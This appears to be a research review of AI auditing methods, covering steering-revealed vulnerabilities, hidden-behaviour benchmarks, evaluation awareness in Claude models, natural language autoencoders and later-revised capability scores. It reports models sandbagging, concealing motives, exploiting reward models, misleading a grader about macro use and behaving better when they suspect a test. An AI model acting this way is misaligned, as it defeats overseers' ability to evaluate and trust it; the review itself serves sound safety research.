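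For each harmful request, the researchers then ran an automated search for a vector that, when added to the model's activations, would make it start to comply. The search could use a vector as large as the one from training, at the same layer, but without being given its direction. As a control, they added random vectors of the same size. They also fine-tuned both versions on harmful examples and counted the training steps until each complied with 80% of harmful requests.

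| Test | Gemma: original / altered | Llama: original / altered | Qwen: original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Complies under the targeted vector | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Complies under a random vector | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Training steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Jiang and colleagues use the term audit gap for the difference between the safety that purely observational audits can certify and the vulnerability that an intervention reveals. A large enough disturbance might break any model, but the random vectors had little effect, so the altered models must be weak in particular directions. The researchers also found faster fine-tuning on a separate set of harmful examples that they had not used to build the models.

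To compare how easily models give way, the researchers propose a Latent Vulnerability Score. For one request it is

LVS = max(0, *S* − *S*′) / (log(1 + *d*) + 0.0001)

where *S* is a harmlessness score for the model's normal reply, *S*′ is the score for its reply under the added vector, and *d* is the vector's length. If the harmlessness score falls by 1, a vector of length 10 gives an LVS of about 0.42 and a vector of length 100 gives about 0.22, so a model scores higher if a smaller push does the same damage. A model's overall score is the median across requests. At the layer in question, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals.

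A model that is already harmful has an LVS close to zero because it has no harmlessness left to lose, so a low LVS is reassuring only if the model also behaves well without the push. Scores also depend on the scale of a model's activations, which makes them hard to compare between model families. For Qwen, the difference in LVS between the two versions was not statistically clear, but the difference in the share of requests the model complied with was.

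Whether the intervention overturns an audit depends on what the audit concluded. A conclusion that the altered Gemma model refuses direct harmful requests is still true, but the intervention overturns a conclusion that its weights were safe to publish, because anyone who downloads the weights can add a vector or fine-tune them. The finding is much less important for a model that customers can reach only through a chat window, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompting alone would exploit the weakness.

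On Llama, though, text alone may have been enough to show it. The altered version complied with 5 of 15 simple jailbreaks and the original with none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to chance because it was reversed for Gemma. But when they ran an automated search for jailbreak text on 25 harmful requests, the altered Llama complied with 52% and the original with 16%. The result on the 15 jailbreaks may have been an early sign of a real weakness that a larger behavioural test would have confirmed.

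### The same audit on released models

Jiang and colleagues also audited five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests. Four of the models had ordinary safety training. The fifth, Dolphin, was a version of Llama 3 without that training and served as a check that the audit could detect harm. Dolphin complied with 73% of the requests before any intervention.

Of the other four models, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a specific weakness. It complied with 16 of the 60 requests when the researchers steered it away from refusal, and with 8 when they used a random vector of the same size (*p* = 0.008). One such result among roughly sixteen comparisons could be due to chance, but stronger steering gave a clearer difference (*p* = 0.001). The targeted search found no clear difference in Qwen2.5-7B, and neither method found one in the remaining three models.

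This is mildly reassuring about those three models. With only 60 requests, though, a true rate of about 5% could still produce a count of zero. The steering test was also less direct than before, because a released model has no deliberately harmful counterpart from which to calculate the harmful direction. The researchers present their altered models as proof that such models can exist and make no claim about how common they are.

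### Fifty-six hidden behaviours and a better tool

The auditing game and the experiments on altered models each used few models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour has four versions, because the model learned it either from documents that describe it or from conversations that demonstrate it, and then received one of two kinds of training against confessing.

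The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which uses another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

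More evidence sometimes made the agent less accurate. When it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. It spent much of its limited budget following Petri's leads instead of pursuing its own questions. The transcripts did help it identify models that defer too much to users, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17.

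The worst tool steered the target model towards honesty and cut the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. An auditor reading these results in February 2026 could reasonably have concluded that honesty steering was useless for finding hidden behaviour.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) later tried a different version of steering on the same models. They took their honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a specific mistake and then either admitted or hid it. Their two methods also steer more selectively, changing a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary drawn by a classifier.

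On the models that had learned from documents, the agent now found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original steering tool. Nobody had changed the models, so this is a clear case of a better method finding what an older one missed. The result also overturned a conclusion about honesty steering. Sheshadri and colleagues were right that their tool made the agent less successful, but that finding did not extend to honesty steering in general. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new scenarios and the selective steering for the improvement, but did not separate their effects on this benchmark.

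The improvement is smaller when compared with the best of the earlier tools. On the same two groups of models, the tool that writes varied openings had already reached 86.6% and 82.6%. An auditor who had tried several methods in February would have found most of these behaviours without the new tool. Herbster and colleagues also didn't report results for the models that had learned from conversations, which were the models on which the earlier tools had helped least.

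Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. False reports can be very common. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an earlier method that adds a small set of trained weights to a model so that it describes its own behaviour. Across seven implanted behaviours, its rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. For the behaviours it never detected, over 95% of its reports described the wrong behaviour. A newer method, which trains the added weights separately for each model, detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. However, it needs the developer's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

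### From implanted properties to ones that arise in training

Nobody trained released models to behave like Cedar, so these experiments may be limited evidence about properties that arise in ordinary training. Failures to detect a hidden property carry over better than successes. If an auditor argues that sandbagging would have shown up in the transcripts, Cedar is a counterexample, so the argument needs further support, but this doesn't show that the auditor's model is sandbagging.

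A method that works on a model organism may still fail on a model whose hidden property developed differently. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, so implanted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their most encouraging result, that one demonstration may be enough to undo a password lock. A model that underperforms in pursuit of some goal might resist training, or perform well during it and go back to underperforming elsewhere.

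Implanted properties can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither model had to reason in writing about when to do it. A current model that sandbagged without such training would probably have to reason in writing, where an auditor might read it. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, and made no false accusations, in a practice game with simpler models. Some of those models had been trained on examples from a model instructed to do badly.

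Some model organisms fall between the two cases. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from zero to 40.7%, although the training examples contained no such answers. Their honesty steering raised the model's score on an honesty benchmark above its original level but left 21% to 24% of answers misaligned. The steering vector came from the model before fine-tuning, so it can carry over to a property that nobody demonstrated directly, though here it corrected only part of the problem.

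None of these experiments can show how common hidden properties are, because the researchers chose how many models would have them. Yet the chance that a flagged model is actually sandbagging depends on how common sandbagging is. Suppose a test flags every sandbagging model and one honest model in three. In a group like the game's, with two sandbagging models and three honest ones, it would flag three models, two of them correctly. If only one released model in a hundred sandbagged, the test would flag about 34 in every hundred, and 33 of those would be honest.

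## Interpretability findings on released models and their reliability

Since 2025, Anthropic has used interpretability methods to re-examine behavioural evaluations of its released Claude models, but these models have no implanted property to check the findings against. Most of this work concerns evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does elsewhere.

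### A model that remarked on its tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often wrote during evaluations that the situation looked like a test. For example, when a simulated user kept switching to the opposite political opinion, the model replied that people don't change their minds like that and that the user seemed to be testing it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing, gives three estimates of how often the model made such remarks. Anthropic's automated auditor, a language model that plays out scenarios with the tested model, recorded refusals or remarks of this kind in about 13% of its transcripts. AISI found remarks 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, found unambiguous references to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22%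 for Opus 4.1. The figures differ partly because each evaluator wrote its own scenarios, and implausible scenarios draw more remarks. The comparisons with older models are more informative, and both show a large rise.

AISI also asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether various situations were tests or real use, and it distinguished them about as well as earlier models did. So the ability to recognise a test was probably not new, and Sonnet 4.5 just mentioned being tested more often. If so, earlier models may have recognised their tests without mentioning it. A finding about one model can therefore weaken the results of completed audits of other models.

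In Apollo's tests, Sonnet 4.5 used strategic deception in 0% of cases, while the comparison models did so in up to 12%. But in at least some tests, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected an evaluation, and Apollo said it could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate. This possibility is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the low rate as evidence of honesty, though Apollo had no evidence that the model was deceptive elsewhere. In early 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal alignment assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also often remarked that it was being tested.

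Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that its conclusions about Sonnet 4.5 still held. The model mostly remarked on being tested in scenarios that a human reader would also find suspicious, and it made no such remark in many that were more plausible. Staff had also used early versions for ordinary work and had not seen behaviour that differed much from that in the tests. This is the strongest of these reasons because the work was not a test, although ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to blackmail someone or destroy evidence. The argument from plausible scenarios assumes that a model that doesn't mention a test hasn't recognised one, which Anthropic examined using steering.

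### Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from recognition

To find vectors that might correspond to recognising a test, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. People or another model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" were among those whose activation on Anthropic's misalignment tests grew most between an early training snapshot and the final model.

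Anthropic chose four of these features, six related ones, and four vectors calculated from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted a prompt introducing a fictional scenario with one introducing a real scenario. The researchers suppressed each of the 14 vectors in turn, at every token, while the model worked through three sets of tests. The main set consisted of "honeypots", invented situations designed to draw a model into harmful behavior, such as deleting evidence against itself.

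| Test | Sonnet 4.5 remarked on a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 scenarios) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | — |

Forum discussions of this study often cite a rise in misaligned actions to roughly 8%, which matches the highest result on the honeypots, given by Anthropic as 8–9%. Most vectors produced misaligned actions at rates between 1% and 5%, or none, and the effect was smaller or absent on the other two tests. The figure is therefore accurate for the worst case on one test, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed a situation was real.

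The model's true rate of misaligned actions without steering could also have been above zero. By the rule of three, observing none in 100 scenarios is compatible with a rate of up to about 3% across scenarios of that kind, and observing none in 50 is compatible with up to about 6%. The steered rate of a few percent on research sabotage falls within that range, and only the higher honeypot rates clearly exceed it. Anthropic had also trained the model on scenarios very similar to the honeypots, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar scenarios.

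Steering also affected longer conversations. Anthropic repeated 50 of its automated audits with the same kinds of vectors, and several of the vectors increased the behaviour the auditor found concerning. In one audit, the model managed a mine that was poisoning the water of nearby villages. Unsteered, it called the scenario a test and refused to take part. When steering suppressed "fake or suspicious content", the model kept prioritising production even after reading that a clinic had received 47 poisoned patients. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or the direction of the scenario, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

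### Whether the steering changed only awareness

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might make it behave badly, so Anthropic also steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. The random features reduced the model's remarks about testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This is good evidence that the choice of feature mattered, but it is weaker evidence about the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale those vectors to the same length as the random ones.

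One of those four vectors produced the study's most striking example. The model, in the role of a company assistant, had leaked trade techniques to students and could delete the files before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unverbalised awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without any written reasoning, which is unusual for it, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

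A vector might also combine awareness of being tested with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Subtracting it would then make the model behave worse even if awareness had no effect. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. The possibility is serious because Jiang and colleagues' altered models refused harmful requests until a small vector made them comply, and that experiment did not involve recognising a test.

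As a further control to separate the two explanations, researchers could apply the same vectors while the model answers plainly harmful requests in ordinary conversation, where it has no reason to suspect a test. If it complied more often there as well, the vectors would be weakening its refusals in general. Awareness would be the better explanation if compliance rose only in scenarios the model would otherwise have recognised as tests. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent, so the company wants more systematic ways to choose the strength and measure the damage steering does.

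Some of the evidence doesn't depend on steering. The researchers collected 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final model gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the responses that didn't mention one, the four features predicted misalignment weakly but better than chance, so they probably play a small part in the model's normal behaviour.

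The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's score with

*s*(4.5) + *α* × (*s*(4.5) − *s*(4))

If Sonnet 4.5 gives a token a score of 3 and Sonnet 4 gives it 1, then with *α* = 1 the new score is 5. The amplified model mentioned that it was being tested more often and earlier. In one case it identified a test that Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had some tendency to make such a remark. Neither result shows how much awareness changed the model's actions.

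The steering study weakens the evidence that Sonnet 4.5 would behave as well in real situations as it did in the honeypots. It doesn't show that the model would behave worse, because the misbehavior came from a steered version that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The recorded result of zero misaligned actions in 100 honeypots is still correct.

The comparison with Sonnet 4 mostly stands. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 remained far better even when steered. On the honeypots, the worst steered result of 8–9% is too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to distinguish in 100 scenarios, so awareness might account for the whole improvement. However, nobody steered Sonnet 4. If it also recognised some of the tests, its 11% rate may be an underestimate. These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that awareness explains part of the improvement but not all.

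### Turning activations into text

Steering requires researchers to decide in advance which concept to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that describes an activation in ordinary English without being told what to look for. It uses three copies of the model under study:

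1. The first copy, which stays unchanged, reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and rescale the activation to length 1.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, consists only of the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, but never the original text or the activation, and outputs a vector.

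The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstructor's vector *ĥ*:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the original was (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produced (0.8, 0.6). The loss would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To judge the reconstructions, the researchers compare their average loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstructions averaged 0.08 and that guess averaged 0.40, the reconstructions would explain 1 − 0.08/0.40, or 80%, of the variation. The autoencoders for Claude models explained between 60% and 80%.

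Training improves the verbaliser and the reconstructor together. The reconstructor learns to produce vectors closer to the originals, and the verbaliser earns more reward for descriptions that lead to a lower loss. This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made them readable by first training both models on another Claude model's short summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

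The method has led to at least one discovery that researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language long before it began to answer. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Researchers have no equivalent record for checking a claim that a model secretly recognises a test.

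### Signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to 16 evaluations that Anthropic had already reported in its system cards, seven on alignment and nine on capabilities. They selected 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one, and had another model judge whether any description referred to a test. If even one did, they classified the whole transcript as showing awareness of being tested. In a check on 186 descriptions, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

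By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of the test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account of the research for general readers, reports a rate of 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and 16% on a test of whether the model destroys files while coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's chat site, from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

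The 5% threshold is close to the measure's error rate. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. That is 4%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up because a single flagged description is enough to flag a transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with no awareness in them. Evaluations a little above 5% might therefore show nothing unusual, though 16% and 26% are harder to explain this way.

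The method also misses some of the model's awareness of being tested. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in its own words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. If a remark about testing takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it entirely about 60% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention a test, so more samples might not solve the problem. Running the verbaliser on every token would also take a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each one it describes.

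The researchers re-analysed nine alignment evaluations from the original audit of Opus 4.6. In six of them, they found almost no sign that the model knew it was being tested, either in the autoencoder's descriptions or in what the model wrote. The autoencoder gives no reason to doubt the results of those six, but it doesn't show that the model took them for real situations, because the method missed so much on the blackmail test.

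### A belief about testing or a reaction to format

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure indirectly. They changed conditions that ought to make the model more or less likely to think it was in a test, and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They did this in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and found more awareness in the evaluations.
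- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of testing on six evaluations. The measure rose and fell accordingly, even on general-knowledge and science questions where the model never mentioned a test. In the three re-analysed alignment evaluations that had shown some awareness, steering away from testing also reduced it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

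These results show that the descriptions respond to something in the model that differs between tests and real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this need not be a belief about testing. An internal state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks, or only that it is laid out like a benchmark question, would have passed the same three checks.

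The criteria for awareness strengthen this objection. The judge counted a description as aware if it mentioned that a text matched the format of SWE-bench, or that the model was working through a question in the style of GPQA, a science benchmark. A model may recognise a benchmark's format from its training data without inferring who is asking or why. A student who pastes an old exam question into a chat window also produces text in an exam format. Format recognition alone could account for most of the 26% on SWE-bench Verified.

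Steering is the least convincing of the three checks. The researchers added a vector calculated from a prompt about testing, and the verbaliser then described the changed activations as being about testing. This shows that the verbaliser can detect an added vector of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model's unaltered activations contained a belief about testing.

Probes for evaluation awareness have the same confound, since they may respond to the layout of a test. A fairer experiment would vary purpose and layout independently, using real requests that look like benchmark questions and tests that look like ordinary messages. If a measure follows the appearance of the prompt in both groups, it is measuring format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a step towards this by including, as a harder comparison, real conversations that users had tried to turn towards harmful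 content, which resemble the alignment tests in subject.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and do not claim that a reading of 20% means a 20% belief in being tested. They prefer the autoencoder to asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, because the model could lie or, when asked, work out something it had not noticed before. But the autoencoder's verbaliser is a full language model, and they accept that it could also infer more than the activation contains.

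### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The disagreement about belief comes from what the reconstruction loss rewards. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words to find the right vector. If so, the claim about the model's choice could be true, false or absent without affecting the loss. In their terms, a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

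Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the content of a description matters. They gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that rewarded even numbers and then asked for an odd one. The model usually replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often. The evidence came from this change in behaviour, not from the reconstruction loss. Šekrst and Geld accept that the result shows a causal link between the activation and the answer, but argue that it doesn't settle whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer, since steering could affect all of these in the same way. The experiment was also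 fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each activation, the test compared several descriptions to see which one let the reconstructor produce the closest match to the original activation. The verbaliser's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against copies of itself in which another model had changed one claim to something absent from the conversation. With 35 conversations, the uncertainty range is about 47% to 73%, so this result is compatible with guessing.

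Denamganaï had to assume that the unedited description was true, which may have made the result look worse than it was. If the original claim was already false, an edit only replaces one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect either to do better. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were either unsupported or directly contradicted by the text the model had read. The highest figure was for Qwen2.5-7B.

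In one example, the text gave a musician's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was giving someone's real name, but the three names it included were all wrong. This pattern explains how descriptions with so many errors can still be useful. A judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

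Lek and colleagues checked claims against the preceding text, so their error rates may include descriptions that correctly report what the model expects to come next but have no support in that text. An invented name still contradicts a text that gives a different one, whatever the model expected. When Lek and colleagues trained three new autoencoders by the same method, an index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate in either case.

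In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) directly measured how much individual claims contribute to another Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder's reconstructions by changing one specific claim at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since the test often failed to detect even a topic known to be in the activation. The reconstructions still worked after paraphrasing but failed when the content words were masked, so they seem to depend more on a text's general subject than on its details.

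In small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known, Dingeto also found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret as something else. A separately trained reconstructor could not use them. Researchers have found no sign of this in the released autoencoders they have checked so far. Denamganaï found that rewording descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. Those changes would probably have broken a private code.

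For a safety audit, this evidence supports reading the descriptions for their general subject and ignoring the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give similar advice and also recommend trusting a claim more when it recurs at several tokens, because recurring claims about the text were more often true. They don't apply this advice in their own measure of evaluation awareness, which counts a transcript as showing awareness if even one of 50 descriptions indicates it. Researchers could test a stricter version that requires several descriptions to agree, and report how the rates change.

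All these checks test claims about the text, and nobody has measured how often the descriptions are right about what a model intends or believes. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite an instruction not to, and set a variable stating that it had used none. Anyone can confirm both facts by reading the script. The descriptions suggested that the variable was meant to mislead the grader, but the autoencoder is the only evidence of that intent.

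### The standing of the Opus 4.6 evaluations

None of these findings rebuts an evaluation of Opus 4.6, because the autoencoder revealed no harmful action that the evaluations had missed. The findings could still undercut an evaluation, depending on what it was meant to show.

Defects in the benchmark aside, a model that solves problems on SWE-bench Verified has shown that it can do them, even if it recognises the benchmark. Recognition would matter if it led the model to recall a memorised answer or to hold back, but the autoencoder results are not evidence of either. The conclusion that Opus 4.6 can do these tasks therefore stands.

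The test of destructive coding is different, because good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. If an auditor had 1,000 clean runs and set aside the 16% that the method marks as aware, the remaining 840 would still support a ceiling of about 0.36% on the rate of destructive behaviour, compared with 0.3% for the full set, provided they were otherwise representative. Excluding the marked runs therefore weakens the conclusion only slightly if the method is accurate. But the blackmail test suggests that the method might miss most cases of awareness. The conclusion could then be much weaker, though the same unreliability makes it hard to say by how much.

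The autoencoder adds little on the blackmail test itself, because the model had already written in some transcripts that it suspected a test, which gave readers a reason to doubt its good behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions do extend that doubt to other transcripts. In one, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The difference between believing in a test and noticing that a scenario looks artificial may matter less here, since either could make the model more careful than it would be in a convincing situation.

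The autoencoder results also weaken a type of check that Anthropic had used before. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reviewed the records of its tests for dangerous capabilities, by hand and with another model, and found no sign of deception or evaluation awareness. If a model can recognise a test without its output showing this, reviewing the output can't rule out that it did. The Opus 4.6 findings come from a different model and different tests, so they don't show that Sonnet 4.5 recognised the capability tests, but they make the clean review only weak evidence that it didn't.

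### Searching for a hidden motivation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model whose hidden motive they already knew. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on invented research about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It exploited these supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, while concealing why. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits.

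According to Anthropic, agents with the autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder was not trained on the invented research, but it started as a copy of the altered model and so carried over some knowledge of that research. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

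The autoencoder helped, but how much depended on the conditions. Agents that could search the altered model's first-stage training data did well without it, because a search for "reward model" led them directly to the invented research. The autoencoder also had to read a layer near the middle of the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on a later layer, its descriptions covered the habits but not the motive.

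A success rate of 12% to 15% means a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a released model has a hidden motive, and the method never gives false positives. After one failed search, the auditor's estimate should fall only to about 9%.

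## Published evaluation results that later changed

The interpretability work on Claude models raised doubts about some evaluations without changing any published figure. In other cases, researchers have revised the figure or their account of what a model did. They did so after eliciting more from the model, changing the scoring, finding faults in the test or searching old records again. The safety conclusion usually changed much less than the figure.

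### Stronger elicitation

The best-known revision concerns CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in 2024. In one group of tests, the model reads the source code of a program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory, and must write an input that exploits it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models had "a ways to go" on the benchmark and, in their current form, were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But their prompt allowed the model to give only an answer in a fixed format, with no written reasoning.

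Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests with a system called Naptime. It lets a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and it checks each solution automatically. They also varied the number of separate attempts, which shows how much each change contributed:

| Model and method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
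|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Meta's prompt | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Naptime | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Critics of AI companies' evaluations cite this revision from 5% to 100%. Most of the increase came from the tools and the room to reason, since twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20. The same tools barely raised the score of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an auditor can't correct for poor elicitation by adding a fixed amount to every score. The prompt's wording also affected results. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in twenty attempts with Naptime, and up to 0.72 when the prompt included an instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability.

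The new scores contradict the claim that language models do badly on these tests, but they don't show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Every test program contains a flaw that the model can reach by typing an input, whereas a real attacker must first work out where to look in a large system. Meta's benchmark no longer supported its conclusion about practical impact, but Glazunov and Brand broadly agreed with that conclusion. They thought language models still needed substantial progress before they would matter in a security researcher's daily work.

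Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research and development, with one attempt per task, and later recalculated it to allow several attempts, which gave about 0.72. Extra attempts can easily raise a score this much. If a model has a 15% chance of passing a task on each independent try, its chance of passing at least once in eight tries is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%. The higher score is more relevant when users can check outputs with little effort and keep the best one, and the lower score is more relevant when the model works alone and has only one attempt. The recalculation is not known to have changed DeepMind's conclusion about risk.

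In 2025, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. But if elicitation explains even half of the 0.30 gap between the older model's two scores, it affected the results far more than the change of model, which made a difference of 0.03.

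### Corrections to METR's time horizons

METR has also revised its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a person when METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Companies and researchers use it as a rough measure of how much work a model could do without help, including work that might be dangerous.

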